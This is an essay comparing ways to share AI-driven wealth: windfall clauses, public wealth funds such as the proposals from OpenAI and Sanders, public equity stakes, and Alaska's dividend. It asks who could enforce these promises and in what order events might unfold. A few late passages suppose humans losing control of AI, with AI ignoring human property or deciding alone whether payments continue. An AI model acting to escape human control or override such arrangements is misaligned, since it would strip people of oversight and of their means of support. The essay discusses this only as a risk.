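| Instrument | Who owes what | When payment starts | Who enforces it | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | An AI company owes part of its extremely large profits | When profits pass a set share of world output | Courts, if the contract lets somebody sue | Accounting tricks, or moving profits to a company that never signed |
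| Public wealth fund | The state owes citizens income from assets it holds | When the fund has assets and lawmakers approve a payout | Lawmakers and voters | A new law, or smaller payouts |
| Equity in individual accounts | Nobody owes anything more once people own the shares | When the shares pay dividends or people sell them | Courts that protect property | Owners sell too cheaply, or the company moves its profits elsewhere |
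| Legal right to a basic income | The state owes everyone a regular payment | On the date the law sets | Courts | Repeal, stricter eligibility rules or inflation |

### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies commit early to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The clause has brackets, like an income tax, based on a company's profits as a percentage of gross world product (GWP).

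| Part of profits, as a share of GWP | Share the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, or just under 10% of the total.

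Payments would start late. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so the 20% rate would apply only to annual profits above $1.2 trillion, more than any company has ever earned. The total owed would also be smaller if several companies shared the same profit. One company with profits of 9% of world output would owe about 1.6% of world output. Ten companies that each earned 0.9% would together owe only 0.08%, about a twentieth as much. A company could therefore greatly reduce its payments by splitting itself up, unless the contract prevented it.

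O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what the promise would have cost a company in 2019 that had a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060. After discounting by roughly 10% a year, they got about $650 million, or around 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. (A rate of exactly 10% gives closer to $1 billion.)

They argue that the low expected cost also makes the clause legal. American courts judge a corporate gift by what managers could expect when they promised it, not by its eventual cost. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when the company had recently been worth $100 million, and he eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them.

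This legal argument weakens as the windfall gets closer. If the same company had a 50% chance of owing $488 billion a year starting in five years, the expected cost would be about $1.7 trillion. Few boards could justify to their shareholders a gift of that size, so companies have to sign while the profits still look unlikely.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company might exploit loopholes or refuse to pay. They think careful drafting would help with loopholes, but that the clause alone probably can't solve the problem of refusal. They also accept that taxes might be better overall, but the clause needs only a company's agreement, not a political majority, and it could pay people in every country.

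OpenAI once made a similar promise. In 2019, it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, in a restructuring that gave the nonprofit in return about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if their price rose enough. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions, so the promise had some legal force. But the cap was meant for a future in which AI profits became enormous, and in that case a quarter of the company could be worth much less than everything above the cap.

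### What companies and governments proposed in 2026

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains that this would include people with no money in financial markets. OpenAI calls the ideas in its paper "intentionally early and exploratory", and The Decoder points out that the company leaves open how to finance the fund, so there is no commitment to honour until someone agrees to pay for it.

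In June, President Trump told reporters that making the public partners in the AI revolution "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for giving Americans equity in AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate shares and that Anthropic was not taking part.

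The stake under discussion in July was 5% of OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values it at $42.6 billion and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants every leading American AI company to contribute the same share. OpenAI's stake would be worth about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each person would get about $6 a year.

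Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes OpenAI's talks with the administration as very preliminary. One option was to put the shares in "Trump accounts", investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Shares placed in them would not go to the adults who may be the first to lose their jobs to AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would go much further, imposing a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Seven commissioners would manage the fund and could use its votes to block company decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

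Companies that reinvest their profits may pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay people. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, it would have about 60% of its original holding after ten years, and the public would have lost many of its votes.

*AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that most Americans think AI companies should hand over half their stock. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026). But in October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described AI wealth funds as an idea in circulation, and none of these proposals yet obliges anyone to pay.

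### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Altman and Sanders both cite Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1969, the state received $900 million for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay and spent it within a few years. In 1976, before oil flowed through the new pipeline, voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties and similar revenue into a Permanent Fund.

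The amendment protects the fund's principal, which the state can use only for investments that produce income, but it doesn't protect the income itself. An ordinary law created the dividend and set a formula that gave residents roughly half of the fund's average yearly earnings over five years.

Alaska's politicians followed the dividend formula for more than thirty years. When they asked voters in 1999 whether the government could spend some of the Permanent Fund's earnings, about 83% said no. But in 2016, after a collapse in oil prices had left the state with a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend.

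A state senator and two former legislators sued over the dividend, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the state in 2017. Alaska's constitution generally forbids lawmakers from reserving revenue permanently for one purpose. Voters had made an exception for the fund's principal but not for the dividend, so the dividend competes for money every year with schools, roads and other state spending.

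| Year | Dividend per person | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First payment |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last payment under the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | The governor's veto |
| 2020 | $992 | Lawmakers set the amount |
| 2022 | $3,284 | High oil prices; includes energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Worth less than a third of the 1982 payment after inflation |

The principal survived because changing the constitution takes two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters. Only an ordinary law and its own popularity protected the dividend. It was still popular enough to help Mike Dunleavy, who won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore full payments, but legislators refused to fund them. The formula remains in the law, and in 2025 it would have paid more than three times the actual dividend.

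The money withheld from Alaska's dividend mostly paid for public services. Lawmakers could instead have brought back a personal income tax, which the state has not had since 1980. Cutting the dividend took the same amount from every resident, which was a much larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's.

A legal right to a basic income could be just as easy to weaken. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a tax-funded basic income if all national income goes to the owners of capital. Their model shows why people might need the payment, but not what would stop a later government from cutting it. In 1960, the US Supreme Court ruled that workers who had paid into Social Security had no contractual right to their pensions, so Congress could change them. A government can also let inflation reduce the payment's value. Iran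 began paying most of its people 455,000 rials a month in 2010, then left the amount unchanged for years while prices multiplied.

An AI fund would be safer if the constitution protected the payout as well as the principal, perhaps by setting the payout at a fixed percentage of the fund's value. The payout would then fall if the fund lost value, but lawmakers couldn't divert it to other uses, such as schools.

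### Why it matters who owns shares at the start

Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* why a late or broken promise could do lasting damage. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to become more concentrated over time. They think he was wrong about the past, when machines needed workers. As the rich accumulated more machines, each machine earned less and wages rose. Full automation would remove this check on concentration because machines would no longer need workers.

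The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If nearly all income came from capital, the coefficient for income could reach 0.95. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

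Many families would start with little or nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42% owned no stock in 2022. Poorer families with some wealth often hold much of it in a house, which is of little use to an automated economy. Ordinary investors also can't easily buy into young private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000.

Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose one family has $1 million and reinvests 90% of its income, while another has $10,000 and reinvests half. Both earn 20% a year. After 30 years, the poorer family has about 17 times its original wealth, but the richer family has about 820 times as much as the poorer one, up from 100 times. A family that had sold its shares would have no wages to buy them back with. This is an argument for a fund whose shares people can't sell, or for accounts that let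 them spend only the income.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise, but doubts that it will reach 100%. That would require either that machines replace people perfectly at everything or that investing in more machines stays worthwhile forever. Rapid progress could prevent the second condition from holding. Suppose a $100 machine earns $25 a year and loses $15 of its value because newer models are better. The owner keeps $10, so savers who want a 5% return will pay for more machines. If progress speeds up and the machine loses $22 a year, the owner keeps only $3, and those savers stop paying for more.

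Albrecht thinks capital's share might instead settle at 50–70%. That would leave workers with substantial wages, but people without assets would still fall far behind. His criticism is more about how to share the wealth than whether to share it. Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital. Albrecht, like ITIF, thinks this would discourage investment and so hurt people who still work.

Taking shares that already exist, as Sanders proposes, would avoid this problem if investors believed it would happen only once. But the government has a commitment problem too, because a Congress that took half of the industry could take more later, and investors would plan for that.

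In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that debates about the economics of AI often rest on key assumptions that go unstated, some of them false or even absurd. Trammell and Patel's forecast of inequality among humans assumes that humans still own the machines and that AI respects their property. If nobody controls the AI, shares may be worthless, even to billionaires.

### Who could enforce a promise in each order

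If abundance comes first and humans keep control, courts and voters can enforce the promise. Alaska's experience suggests that courts and voters could protect a fund for decades but not guarantee the payments. Enforcement would be harder if the owners of AI commanded a robot army or could move their factories abroad. Trammell and Patel calculate that faster growth makes moving easier, because owners can do it just by redirecting new investment. If capital earns 5% a year, a low-tax country that starts level with a high-tax one takes about eight years to hold twice as much of an investor's capital. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes less than a year.

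Trammell and Patel still think democracy could survive after labour loses its value. Power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and AI could spread destructive abilities widely. A society would not be secure, though, if everyone's income depended on the threat of a homemade virus. Trammell and Patel hope people could keep enough power to demand a say without endangering the world, but they don't describe a system that would achieve this.

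People in other countries would have the weakest claim. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones once machines can replace their workers. An American fund would pay Americans, and a farmer in Mali couldn't vote against the senators who ran it. A windfall clause could include the farmer, but someone would still have to make the company pay.

If abundance and loss of control arrive together, a promise to share wealth becomes more expensive to keep just as people become less able to enforce it. Suppose breaking a windfall clause would cost a company $50 billion in fines, legal fees and lost customers. The company would probably keep paying if it owed $1 billion a year, but if it owed $488 billion a year, it could save about ten times the penalty in a year by not paying.

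Handing over shares before the boom would reduce this temptation. Korinek and Lockwood list wealth funds, windfall clauses and broad ownership of AI companies as preparations for an economy that no longer needs much labour, and describe them as insurance against uncertainty about AI. A windfall clause works only if the company keeps choosing to pay, whereas shares the public already owns would have to be taken away, which is harder to do quietly than stopping payments.

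If humans lose control first, neither a contract between humans nor a tax law can bind the AI. Any payments, like the basic income in *AI 2027*, would last only as long as the AI chose to make them. Public shares could help most before humans lose control, when a commission with half the votes might stop a company from taking a dangerous step, while an owner with 5% could only try to persuade the other shareholders.

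### Whether payments would buy consent

Payments could also make people less willing to stop such a step. O'Keefe and colleagues see it as a benefit that people who receive windfall money would be less likely to press for drastic political change. That would be a serious drawback if the change were a halt to dangerous AI research. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. News of OpenAI's possible 5% gift came days after the government delayed GPT-5.6, and Axios notes that a stake would give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release.

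That interest would be small at first. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the government's stake would lose about $4 billion, which is trivial compared with the federal budget. Households could have much more to lose. A family that lived on AI dividends might vote against any pause that threatened those payments, much as Alaskans voted in 1999 to protect their dividends.

Financial security could also make it easier for people to oppose AI development. A bookkeeper with no savings may have to take any job AI creates and support whatever keeps that job going. With a secure income, the bookkeeper can afford to vote for a delay, and an AI researcher can afford to resign. In Jones's models, richer people have less reason to gamble their lives for further gains.

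Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the payments would continue if people chose a pause. If a pause halved the value of AI companies, a fund that held only their shares would lose half its value, whereas a fund with a tenth of its money in them would lose 5%. OpenAI's proposal for a diversified fund is better than Sanders's in this respect, since it would leave people freer to support a pause. But it would give them fewer votes in the AI companies, and they might need those votes to insist on a pause.
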